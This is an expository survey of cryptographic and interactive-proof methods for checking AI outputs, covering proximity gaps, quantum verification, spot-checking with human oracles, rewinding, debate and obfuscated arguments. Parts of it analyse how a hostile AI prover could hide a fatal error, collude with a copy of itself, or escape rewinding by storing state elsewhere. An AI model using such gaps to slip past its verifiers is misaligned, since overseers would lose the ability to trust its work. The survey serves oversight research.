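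To test two tables *f* and *g* together, the verifier picks a random field element *z* and tests the mixture *f* + *zg*. This saves work, but it is safe only if bad tables rarely produce a good mixture. A *proximity gap* guarantees this. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) says that a code has proximity gaps up to a radius γ, with parameters *a* and ε\*, if the following holds for all *f* and *g* and every distance γ′ up to γ. Whenever at least *a* values of *z* put *f* + *zg* within γ′ of a codeword, two codewords match *f* and *g* respectively on the same set of entries, which leaves out at most a fraction γ′ + ε\* of the table. In a field of *q* elements, the chance that a random *z* turns bad tables into a good mixture is then about *a*/*q*.

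The larger γ is, the fewer entries the verifier has to read, because each random entry exposes a table that is further than γ from every codeword with probability at least γ. For a code whose codewords all differ from each other in at least half of their entries, the numbers for 128-bit security are roughly these:

| γ | Entries to read | Status of the proximity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 309 | Proved below this radius |
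| 0.293 | 256 | Proved below this radius |
| 0.5 | 128 | Conjectured below this radius for all Reed–Solomon codes, but false for some |

Designers who assumed the conjecture could make proofs about half as long. In November 2025 Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved it false. For any fixed power of the table's length *n*, some Reed–Solomon code has more unlucky values of *z* than that power. The same month Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved related conjectures behind FRI, STIR and WHIR, three popular versions of the test. About a dozen systems for proving that a program ran correctly use FRI or are planned to use it.

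Neither paper produced a forged proof in any of those systems. Ben-Sasson and colleagues attacked some simple examples, mainly to show how little room there was to improve an existing bound. But the papers removed part of the reason for believing the systems' stated level of security. The conjecture may still hold for many codes. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) established the best possible gaps for Reed–Solomon codes built from randomly chosen points, although practical systems use very regular points because they are faster.

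The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency platform, responded in December 2025 by asking developers for 128-bit security that they could prove without such conjectures, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*. It also offered a $1 million prize for resolving the main questions, which *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys.

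Researchers have since proved stronger results. For radii below 0.293 in the example above, Ben-Sasson and colleagues had already reduced the number of unlucky values of *z* from about *n*² to about *n*, which adds 20 bits of security for a table with a million entries. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) presents a different way of mixing the tables that removes the remaining factor of *n* and adds about 20 more bits.

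AI agents are now doing some of this work. *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) describes a public contest that the foundation opened in August 2026 to raise the proven security of one test problem to 128 bits. Entrants direct their own agents at the problem. A program confirms that each submission proves the original statement, and Lean then checks the proof, so the organisers don't have to trust the agents.

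### Ways to rely on less

Statistically sound protocols avoid all of these problems, but they work best for claims with short witnesses and for computations with few layers. The resources they need grow quickly for longer computations. Chen and colleagues give a statistically sound protocol and a computationally sound one for computations that consult an outside source in several stages. The number of rounds grows roughly with the number of stages multiplied by the circuit's depth in the first protocol, and is constant in the second.

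Another option is to assume only that hash functions are secure. Green gives a reason to expect them to outlast other tools. Public-key encryption needs a mathematical object with enough structure that someone with a secret key can reverse a calculation. People have found only a few such objects, and attackers can exploit their structure. Ordinary ciphers don't need such structure, so their designers can make them as messy as they like, and hash functions are similar in this respect.

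The evidence so far fits this view. Anthropic had Claude work on AES, the most widely used cipher, and Claude made the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the full cipher's 10 rounds, 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack would still require someone to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choice. Claude also improved attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon by a factor of less than ten. Poseidon is a fairly new function designed for use inside SNARKs.

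Ethereum's developers have become more conservative about their choice of hash function. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that they compared five, including Poseidon, and recommended Keccak-256. Keccak-256 is slower in proofs than BLAKE3, but they rejected BLAKE3 partly because fewer people had tried to break it. They are also offering $1 million for weaknesses in Poseidon, according to iProUP's *Ethereum aportará u$s1 millón para hallar vulnerabilidades en Poseidon*. But nobody has proved that any of these functions is secure, and the problems with Fiat–Shamir and the proximity-gap conjectures arise even if the hash has no known flaw.

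A verifier can also demand two proofs of the same claim from different cryptographic families, such as one based on hashes and one based on pairings, and reject the claim unless both pass. A liar then has to defeat both systems. The review group recommended similar combinations for encryption, as NPR reported. Using two proofs takes roughly the combined resources of both, and it doesn't help if they share a weakness, such as the same faulty use of Fiat–Shamir.

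Finally, the verifier can set a deadline. In a live run of Kilian's protocol, a cheating prover has to find a collision before the run ends, because a later one cannot change the verifier's decision. The verifier can choose a new hash function each time and allow only a minute for the answer. A SNARK that anyone can check at any time lacks this protection, unless there is reliable evidence that it existed before its cryptography was broken.

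A deadline limits how long an attack can run, but not how long the prover can spend looking for one beforehand. Claude needed 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack on HAWK, but Green notes that the finished program breaks a deliberately weakened version of HAWK in a few hours. An AI that had discovered a flaw in a family of hash functions months earlier could have a fast program ready, and switching to a new function from the same family might not slow it down.

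### Checking a quantum computer

Cryptographers have already studied how a weaker verifier can check a quantum computer. A quantum computer stores data in *qubits*, which can be in a *superposition* of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. A large one could calculate how certain molecules behave much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, and there may be no short witness that the result is right. Mahadev (2018) showed in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* that an ordinary computer can check such results just by exchanging messages with the quantum computer. Her protocol is sound if the quantum computer cannot solve *learning with errors*, the lattice problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many sums that are each slightly wrong.

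A simpler test, which Mahadev published in the same year with Paul Christiano and three other researchers, illustrates the idea:

1. The verifier uses learning with errors to create a function that gives each output for exactly two inputs. It sends the function to the device but keeps a secret key that lets it find both inputs from the output.
2. The device applies the function to a superposition of all inputs and measures the output, *y*. It sends *y* and is left with a superposition of the two inputs that produce it.
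3. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for either one of the two inputs or the result of a different measurement, which gives a string *d*.
4. The verifier finds both inputs with its key. If it asked for an input, it checks that the device sent one of them. If it asked for *d*, it checks that *d* has an even number of 1s in the positions where the inputs differ.

For example, if the inputs are 0011 and 1010, they differ in the first and last positions, so the first and last digits of *d* must match. An honest quantum device can pass whichever check the verifier chooses, but it cannot obtain both answers for the same *y*, because either measurement destroys the superposition. If an ordinary program could reliably pass both checks, someone could get both answers for the same *y* by restoring the program's saved state, as the extractor in the graph protocol does. Having both answers would solve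 a problem that is infeasible if learning with errors is hard, so under that assumption an ordinary program must often fail.

Mahadev's full protocol uses functions like this to make the device commit to the qubits in an encoded record of its whole computation. The verifier chooses how the device should measure each qubit. It then uses its key to decode the results, which the device cannot decode, and checks whether they fit a correct computation. The verifier needs no quantum equipment, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the computation.

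Two algorithms raised doubts about the assumption in 2026. In July Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft of an algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography. About two weeks later three other researchers proved that his approach could not work, Keyfactor reports. That same month ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to learning with errors, and *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) describes it. This algorithm is not an attack on learning with errors itself, because it needs many more quantum states than the known conversion from one problem to the other can supply. Mahadev's protocol can use unstructured lattices, in which Anthropic's confidence rose.

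Researchers can name problems, such as factoring, where a large quantum computer would have a great advantage, and others where they have found much less advantage after thirty years of searching. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI that is better than people at mathematics in general.

Today's quantum computers make too many errors to run Mahadev's protocol on useful problems. *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that instead used a deadline to get random bits from an untrusted remote machine. A dishonest operator could send bits generated by a secret formula, which would look random to the client but be predictable to the operator.

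The client used a short random seed to generate quantum circuits, sent them over the internet to Quantinuum's 56-qubit computer, and set a short deadline for the answers. Each circuit produces some bit strings more often than others. An ordinary computer can work out which ones, but not quickly enough to meet the deadline. The quantum computer returned about 30,000 strings, averaging 2.2 seconds each. The researchers checked 1,522 of the circuits on several supercomputers, which together performed 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The strings scored 0.32 on a test where a perfect device would average 1 and blind guessing would average 0. From this the researchers certified 71,313 bits of *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the answers were.

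The verifier here needed far more computing equipment than most users have, and every extra qubit can make checking harder. The certificate also covers only a restricted class of cheating operators, under additional assumptions about what they can compute. An operator with a much faster way to simulate the circuits on ordinary chips could meet the deadline with predictable strings that score just as well.

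## Human judgement inside the computation

Suppose an AI writes a long contract and claims that a careful lawyer would approve it. A program can turn the contract into thousands of yes-or-no questions and combine the answers into a verdict, but the answers have to come from a lawyer. The lawyer is an oracle, because the program can query the lawyer but can't compute the answers itself. Chen and colleagues use contracts as an example of work that developers might train an AI to do. The training needs a verdict on each contract, and paying someone to read every contract in full would be too expensive.

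Sum-check fails here because it ends with the verifier computing a polynomial at a random point such as (10, 7). The lawyer can answer question 01 or question 10, but no question corresponds to the point (10, 7).

In principle, the lawyer's answers do determine a value at that point. Suppose there are only four possible questions, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, and the lawyer answers yes, no, yes and yes. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, exactly one polynomial without squares or higher powers matches all four answers. It is 1 − y + xy, where x and y are the first and second digits of the question number. At (10, 7) it equals 1 − 7 + 70 = 64. If the lawyer had also said yes to question 01, the value would be 1. The verifier therefore needs all four answers to find the value, and if each question is 100 bits long, it needs 2<sup>100</sup> answers. It can't take the value from the prover,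 because it relies on this final check to catch a lying prover.

A result *relativises* if it stays true when every party is given the same oracle. The theorem that IP equals PSPACE does not relativise. A random oracle's answer to each question is set by a coin toss and never changes. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that IP is smaller than PSPACE relative to a random oracle, with probability 1.

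Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the questions of a given length. A computer can count the answers one at a time using very little memory, so this problem is in PSPACE. There are about a million 20-bit questions, so a verifier that has time to ask 1,000 of them asks a typical question with probability below 0.1%. If we change the oracle's answer to such a question, an odd count becomes even. But a prover that behaves exactly as before still convinces the verifier almost as often, so the verifier must be wrong about one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues also showed that, relative to a random oracle, some claims that no witness exists have no interactive proof.

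Chen and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has proposed the heuristic that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Its proposer notes that "non-relativising result" has no exact definition and that someone may find a useful exception. The heuristic applies when the verifier relies on something like human judgement, since other techniques are available if a program can do the checking. Relativising is not enough to make a protocol useful, because giving everyone the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the AI's intuition.

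Unlike random oracles, people usually give similar answers to similar questions. A protocol might exploit this pattern if someone could describe it exactly.

### When a single answer decides

Cryptographic assumptions do not remove this obstacle. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no succinct argument system covers every computation that consults a random oracle. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and the verifier only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

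Suppose a contract passes only if the lawyer would approve all 10,000 clauses, and the lawyer would reject exactly one. A dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program and feed it a false "yes" for that clause, so that the program sends the same messages it would send about a good contract. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the lawyer about the bad clause, and it doesn't know which one that is. If it asks about 459 clauses chosen at random, it misses the bad one more than 95% of the time. To find it with 99% probability, it has to ask about 9,900. Cheating this way takes hardly more computing power than proving a true claim, so assuming that some problem is hard for the prover doesn't help.

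Researchers have worked around this result by restricting the computation or the oracle, having the oracle sign its answers, or adding a second prover that argues against the first, as in debate.

### Verdicts that survive some errors

Chen and colleagues restrict the computation to *ε-robust* programs. A program that asks an oracle ℓ questions is ε-robust if, on every input, changing any εℓ or fewer of the answers leaves its output the same. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the program recomputes the later questions after each change. A single changed answer can therefore lead to thousands of different questions, but it counts as only one change.

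For example, suppose a contract needs 10,000 judgements and the verdict stays correct even if 1% of them are wrong. The AI writes down every question with the answer it claims the lawyer would give, and a program confirms that these answers lead to "pass". If the correct verdict is "fail", more than 100 of the answers must be wrong. Each random check therefore finds a wrong answer with probability above 1%, and the probability that 459 checks all miss is below 0.99<sup>459</sup>, or just under 1%. The lawyer answers 459 questions instead of 10,000, and 459 would still be enough for a million judgements. If the verdict stayed correct with only up to 0.5% of answers wrong, the lawyer would have to answer 919.

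As in Kilian's protocol, the AI must commit to its list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. For a large computation, the verifier also needs a way to confirm that the list leads to the verdict without reading the whole list.

One protocol does both with tools from the previous section:

1. The AI sends the root of a hash tree containing the whole list.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a list with this root, that the program would ask exactly these questions given these answers, and that the result is "pass".
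3. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries, which is 200 for the contract. The AI reveals them, and the lawyer answers the same questions.

With 200 checks, the chance of missing every wrong answer is about 13%, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. The protocol relies on a hash tree, so it is only an argument rather than a proof.

### Fixing the answers without cryptography

Chen and colleagues also give statistically sound protocols based on *interactive proofs of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input. The verifier must accept a correct input when the prover is honest and, with high probability, reject any input that differs from every correct one in at least a fraction ε of its entries. It may wrongly accept an input that is almost correct.

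Robustness makes this weaker guarantee sufficient. If the correct verdict on the contract is "fail", then the true list of questions and answers differs in more than a fraction ε of its entries from every list that leads to "pass". When the program can work out all its questions in advance, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The AI and the verifier run a proof of proximity for the claim that the true list leads to "pass". At the end, the verifier needs to read roughly 1/ε entries.
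2. The AI sends these entries. The verifier puts the same questions to the lawyer and rejects if any answer differs.
3. The AI proves, with the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, that the program really asks these questions about this contract.

Steps 2 and 3 together force the AI to send entries from the true list.

*Adaptive* questions, which depend on earlier answers, are harder to handle. Suppose the lawyer first decides whether the contract is a lease, and the program uses the answer to choose its next questions. In step 3 the AI would have to prove a claim about a computation that includes the lawyer's first answer, and the layer-by-layer protocol does not allow this.

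The AI could use another proof of proximity here, but that would establish only that the later questions follow from some list of early answers close to the true one. Many lists may be that close, and the choice of questions may differ between them even if the final verdict is robust. The AI could wait to see which entries the verifier wanted and then pick whichever early list suited it.

To prevent this, the AI sends a *checksum* of each stage's questions and answers at the start. Two different lists that are both close to the true one never have the same checksum. For example, suppose the true list is 4, 7, 2 and the AI can change at most one number. The lists 5, 7, 2 and 4, 8, 2 both add up to 14, so we also compute a second sum, in which the first number is multiplied by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3. This gives 25 for the first list and 26 for the second. Together, the two sums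 distinguish any two different lists with at most one change each.

A checksum that allows for *k* changes needs 2*k* such numbers in a large enough field. It is therefore much longer than a hash when many errors are possible, but it works against a prover with unlimited computing power. The proof of proximity rules out lists that share the true list's checksum but are far from it. The protocol runs one proof of proximity for each stage of questions, starting with the last. It finishes with an ordinary interactive proof about the first stage, which depends only on the contract.

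### An oracle that can answer anywhere

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and can answer at any point in the field, the verifier needs to query it only once, and the computation does not have to be robust.

For example, in the field of 101 numbers, suppose the oracle squares any number it receives, and the program queries it on 3 and then 5. The prover finds a polynomial *G* with *G*(1) = 3 and *G*(2) = 5, which is 2*X* + 1. It encodes the answers in *F*(*X*) = (2*X* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, so *F*(1) = 9 and *F*(2) = 25. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the program accepts given these queries and answers. The verifier then picks a random point, say 10, and the prover reveals that *G*(10) = 21 and *F*(10) = 37. The verifier queries the oracle on 21 and also gets 37. If the prover had claimed a wrong answer to either query, its polynomial *F* would agree with the true one at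 no more than 2 of the 101 points.

A database can act as this kind of oracle, but a lawyer cannot. The database's operator can compute the polynomial that matches all its entries and evaluate it at any point. The verifier has to trust the operator to do this correctly, and the protocol assumes that a lattice problem is hard.

The four protocols compare as follows, where *n* is the length of the input, *D* is the number of layers in the circuit, *d* is the number of stages of questions, and 2<sup>−σ</sup> is the largest acceptable chance of error. The times leave out logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the extra work for cryptography.

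| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known in advance | Statistical | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | About σ/ε |
| Robust, adaptive questions | Statistical | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | About σ*d*/ε |
| Robust, adaptive questions | Computational | 1/ε + *n* | 2/ε for an error of at most 1/2 |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | *n* | 1 |

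For the contract, εℓ is 100. If the circuit has 50 layers, εℓ*D* is 5,000 before counting the other factors, so the statistically sound protocols might save the verifier no computing time at all, though they would still save the lawyer's time, which costs far more.

### Rewinding the AI

A verifier that runs the AI on its own computer can save the AI's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in place of a commitment. After the AI works out its list, the verifier saves the AI's state and asks for one entry. It then restores the saved state before asking for each new entry. The AI's answer about one entry cannot depend on which others the verifier asks for, so the AI can do no better than if it had fixed the list beforehand.

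The resulting protocol is statistically sound, needs no cryptography, and takes about 1/ε questions to the oracle. After reading the circuit once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. Guan and colleagues argue that avoiding cryptography is prudent now that AI is finding faster algorithms. They cite AI-discovered results from 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve logical formulas. If those results are correct, there is also an algorithm that recovers a secret multiplier from a point on an elliptic curve in less than exponential time. Pairing-based SNARKs rely on the multiplier being hard to recover.

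The protocol was tested on circuits with up to 67 million oracle questions, which were answered by a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, in place of a person. The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions, with a chance of error of at most 2<sup>−40</sup>. It was faster than direct evaluation only for circuits with more than about seven million questions, and took an eighth of the time for the largest. The circuits were evidently very robust to wrong answers. If a verdict could withstand at most 1% of answers being wrong, random checks would need about 2,760 questions to reach the same chance of error.

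Rewinding fails if the AI can store information somewhere the verifier does not restore, such as a file on another computer. The verifier therefore has to isolate the AI as well as check its answers.

### Signed answers

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle digitally sign every question and answer. Only the holder of a secret key can make a signature, and anyone can check it with a public key. The prover then gives a succinct argument that it has a complete list of signed answers leading to the verdict. The verifier doesn't need to ask the oracle anything, and the verdict can depend on a single answer.

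Signing each answer works well if the oracle is a database or a program, which can easily sign millions of answers. It saves the lawyer no work, because the lawyer has to answer all 10,000 questions and sign each answer. In the spot-checking protocols, an AI that can predict the lawyer's answers needs the lawyer only for the checks. Signatures also rely on cryptography and on the lawyer keeping the signing key secret.

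The signed protocol can also be zero-knowledge, which is impossible in general without signatures. Suppose a company wants to prove that its secret drug molecule passes a laboratory test. Without signed results, a sceptical partner has to ask the laboratory to test the molecule, so the partner has to know its structure. Chiesa and colleagues formalised this argument, proving that some claims about a random oracle cannot be checked without revealing the witness, even if the verifier has as much time as the original computation took. The proof also covers debates in which only the honest side knows the secret.

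### How realistic is robustness?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes. If a lawyer misjudges one clause in a thousand, a review of 10,000 clauses will contain about ten errors. A rule that rejects the contract after a single "no" would then reject nearly every good contract, so a few errors should not change the verdict.

This argument works well for verdicts that depend on an overall proportion. Suppose a contract passes if at least 90% of its clauses are acceptable. This rule is not robust on every input, since one answer can change the verdict when exactly 90% of the clauses are acceptable. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input in question, so their guarantee covers a contract with 97% acceptable clauses. Mistakes near the boundary are also small. If the AI's list shows at least 90% and passes 459 checks, we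 can be fairly confident that the true figure is at least 89%.

But many contracts have clauses that matter more than the rest, and robustness is least plausible for defects in those clauses. If one clause lets the other party take the company's assets, the contract is bad however good the other 9,999 clauses are. A hostile AI would concentrate on such a clause, and 459 random checks would find it less than 5% of the time.

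Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing each question or taking the majority answer from several people. This helps with random human mistakes but much less with an AI prover that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of 10,000 clauses, giving 1,010,000 answers. The AI can hide one bad clause by falsifying only 51 answers, or about 0.005% of the total. Finding at least one of those 51 with 99% probability would take about 91,000 random checks, roughly nine times the 10,000 answers needed to have one lawyer judge every clause.

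If the questions covered large parts of the contract, a bad clause would affect more of the answers. If each question asks whether a random half of the contract contains anything unacceptable, a single bad clause changes about half the answers, and seven checks will find it with 99% probability. But a lawyer must read 5,000 clauses for each check, or 35,000 for all seven, which is three and a half times the length of the contract.

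Asking more people can make matters worse if they tend to err in the same direction. Suppose a misleading clause fools each lawyer with probability 60%, independently of the others. A single lawyer then approves it 60% of the time, but a majority of 101 lawyers approves it about 98% of the time. Rephrasing the question helps if its wording caused the mistake, but not if the lawyers all overlooked the same court ruling. No protocol in this section would detect the problem, because the AI correctly claims that the lawyers would approve the clause.

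An honest AI might also fail the checks. In the formal model, the honest prover can ask the oracle every question, but in practice it would have to predict most of the lawyer's answers. An AI that predicted 99.5% of them correctly would get through 459 checks without a mismatch only about 10% of the time. The verifier would therefore have to allow some mismatches, and would need more checks to distinguish honest errors from lies.

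Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust. Their protocols also require someone to write the program that turns judgements into a verdict, and for some tasks nobody knows how to write one. Even with such a program, random checks are unlikely to find one fatal clause among 10,000. A second AI with an incentive to expose that clause could point the lawyer to it.

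## Several provers: isolation and debate

A verifier can use a second prover to catch the first one lying. It can question the two separately and compare their answers, as police do with suspects, or make them compete by rewarding each for exposing the other's errors. Competition works even when the answers depend on a lawyer's judgement.

### Suspects in separate rooms

Suppose Alice and Bob claim that you can paint five towns on a ring road red or blue so that no two neighbours match. This is false, because the colours would have to alternate and five is an odd number. A verifier who hasn't noticed this can test the claim:

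1. It picks a town at random and asks Alice for its colour.
2. It tosses a coin and asks Bob, who can't hear Alice, about either the same town or the next one clockwise.
3. It rejects unless the answers match for the same town, or differ for neighbours.

If Alice and Bob could talk, they would always pass. When they are kept apart, they have to rely on a plan made beforehand, and no plan works for all ten possible pairs of questions. The ten rules link Alice's five answers and Bob's five answers in a loop that must change colour five times, but a loop that returns to its starting colour changes an even number of times. Alice and Bob therefore fail at least one round in ten on average, and they pass 44 rounds in a row less than 1% of the time.

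The provers never send a whole colouring, so the verifier can ask about one too long to write down. For example, a short program might describe a network with 2<sup>100</sup> points, and the provers might claim that three colours are enough. Random questions would probably miss a single bad link in such a network, so the provers have to encode the colouring as a low-degree polynomial, which spreads any error widely.

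MIP is the class of claims that a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning isolated provers. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved around 1990 that MIP equals NEXP, the class of claims whose witnesses may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. According to *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024), two provers and one round of questions are enough to check any claim in NEXP.

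Provers can coordinate slightly better if they share *entangled* qubits, which give correlated results even when the qubits are far apart. On the ring road, they could pass about 97.6% of rounds instead of 90%. But the verifier can also set entangled provers harder tasks. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP\*=RE* that an ordinary verifier questioning such provers can check any true claim that a program eventually stops, however long the program runs.

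Isolated provers can share a goal and plan together beforehand, so two copies of one AI could serve as the provers. The verifier only has to keep them from communicating once the questions begin. However, the proof that MIP equals NEXP relies on polynomials, so its method doesn't apply to answers such as legal advice.

### Provers that compete

In *debate*, two provers with opposed goals argue before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. The provers each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner.

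In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide this last disputed point, rather than weigh everything about the two places. Similarly, a novice can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

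Debates of polynomial length can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE if the judge runs in polynomial time and the debaters play perfectly. The proof uses the formula game described earlier. Every question in PSPACE translates into a formula such as "there is an *x*<sub>1</sub> such that for every *y*<sub>1</sub> there is an *x*<sub>2</sub> …, φ is true". Alice claims that the formula is true and chooses each *x*, while Bob chooses each *y*. The judge then puts their choices into φ and declares Alice the winner if the result is true. By the meaning of "there is" and "for every", Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can always win if it is false. Debate cannot settle questions outside PSPACE, for the same reason that protocols with a single prover cannot.

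For the earlier false claim that some bit *y* differs from every bit *x*, Alice has to name *y* first, and Bob wins by choosing the same bit. If the claim is instead that every *x* has a *y* that differs from it, Bob has to go first, and Alice wins by choosing the other bit.

This proof still works with an oracle because the judge evaluates φ only at the values the debaters chose. If φ includes a question for a lawyer, it is always a real question that the lawyer can answer.

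Counting primes shows how debate differs from sum-check. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers have to add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a half she has miscounted, and Alice has to split it the same way. After at most seven splits, she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge tests it. In sum-check, the verifier has no opponent to point out the error, so it checks random points in a large field instead.

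### One step for the judge

An honest Alice has to know the true count, and the best known method for counting the primes up to *N* exactly takes roughly √*N* steps, or about 10<sup>150</sup> for 300-digit numbers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore looked for protocols in which the honest debater, whichever side it is on, needs only polynomial time to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also wanted the judge to do far less work than either debater.

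For the contract with 10,000 clauses, one of their protocols works roughly like this:

1. Alice carries out the whole review and writes down every step, including the lawyer's answer as she predicts it for each clause.
2. Bob checks her work and either accepts it or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step. If the step is a prediction, the lawyer answers the question.

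If Alice's verdict is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by repeating her work. He has nothing to point to if all her steps are right. This works even when the verdict is not robust, as when a single clause would let the other party take the company's assets. The lawyer has to read only that clause, whereas random checks would have to cover nearly all the clauses.

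For a computation of *T* steps with questions of length *ℓ*, each debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time and the verifier needs O(*ℓ* log *T*). The lawyer answers a fixed number of questions regardless of *T*. The protocol also limits what the debaters can say to the lawyer. For example, Bob's choice among 10,000 clauses carries about 13 bits, although Alice may have written the clause he picks.

The verifier doesn't have time to read everything Alice writes, so it uses *cross-examination*, in which it questions fresh copies of a debater, none of which can see what the others were asked. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had used this method to handle ambiguity in debates between people, where a debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited the argument. If the opponent can ask a saved copy of the debater what it meant, and that copy doesn't know which point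 is now in dispute, the debater has to settle on a meaning in advance. Cross-examination combines isolation with competition. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, and this result also holds relative to an oracle.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. One version of the protocol allows for this by having Alice state, at each step, the probability that a person would say yes. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she thinks three people in four would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the verifier asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

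The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the verdict is. If changing every probability by at most δ changes the chance of a "pass" by less than *K*δ, the protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to *K*². When a verdict depends on every clause, *K* can be as large as the number of clauses, and the protocol then no longer reduces the human work. With *K* = 1 the number of judgements is fixed, but the constants in the published protocol bring it to about 20 million for one disputed step. Those constants are probably far from the best possible.

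In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the question is what a circuit with *m* gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

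The same method works on the judge's own calculations. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to a faulty step. This lets a judge who reads O(log *n*) bits settle any question in PSPACE about an input of *n* bits. The judge can't do much better, because an answer that depends on every bit of a million-bit input requires reading at least 20 bits. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and nobody has yet worked out how many bits the judge must read when the debaters' computing power is realistic.

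### What debate assumes

Debate works only if Bob gains when Alice loses. The debaters must not collude, which is hard to guarantee if they are copies of one AI. Bob also has to be about as capable as Alice, or he will miss her errors. Finally, the judge has to answer the last, narrow question correctly.

Debate also requires that a lie be harder to sustain than to refute. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. It holds in the contract review because Alice writes out every step, so Bob can find an error by repeating her work. But the claim can fail when the full argument is too long to write out, which is when debate is most useful.

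### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string would move. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her statements is false. To know which one, he would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048. Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either. If Bob guesses, she splits the range he chose and makes the same claim about each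 part. His chance of ending up at the factor is less than one in 10<sup>300</sup>.

A dishonest Bob can use the same excuse against an honest Alice. She might prove that the number is not prime by giving the test result and a long proof that the test works. He could reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which one debater defends every step and the other says that some unknown step is wrong. Checking a few steps doesn't help, because nearly all of them are correct even in the dishonest argument.

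Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, since an honest debater could explain that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in a proof. They found no such difference in the physics debates. A debater defending a wrong answer there can support it with a relevant subclaim that has about an even chance of being true, then support that subclaim the same way, and so on. The argument soon relies on many false subclaims, but the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

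They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would find a flaw if it had one, either because the argument is not too long or because it fails only when many steps are wrong. This is close to the robustness condition in the previous section. Experts are also often right for reasons they can't turn into steps a layperson could check, so some true answers would lose.

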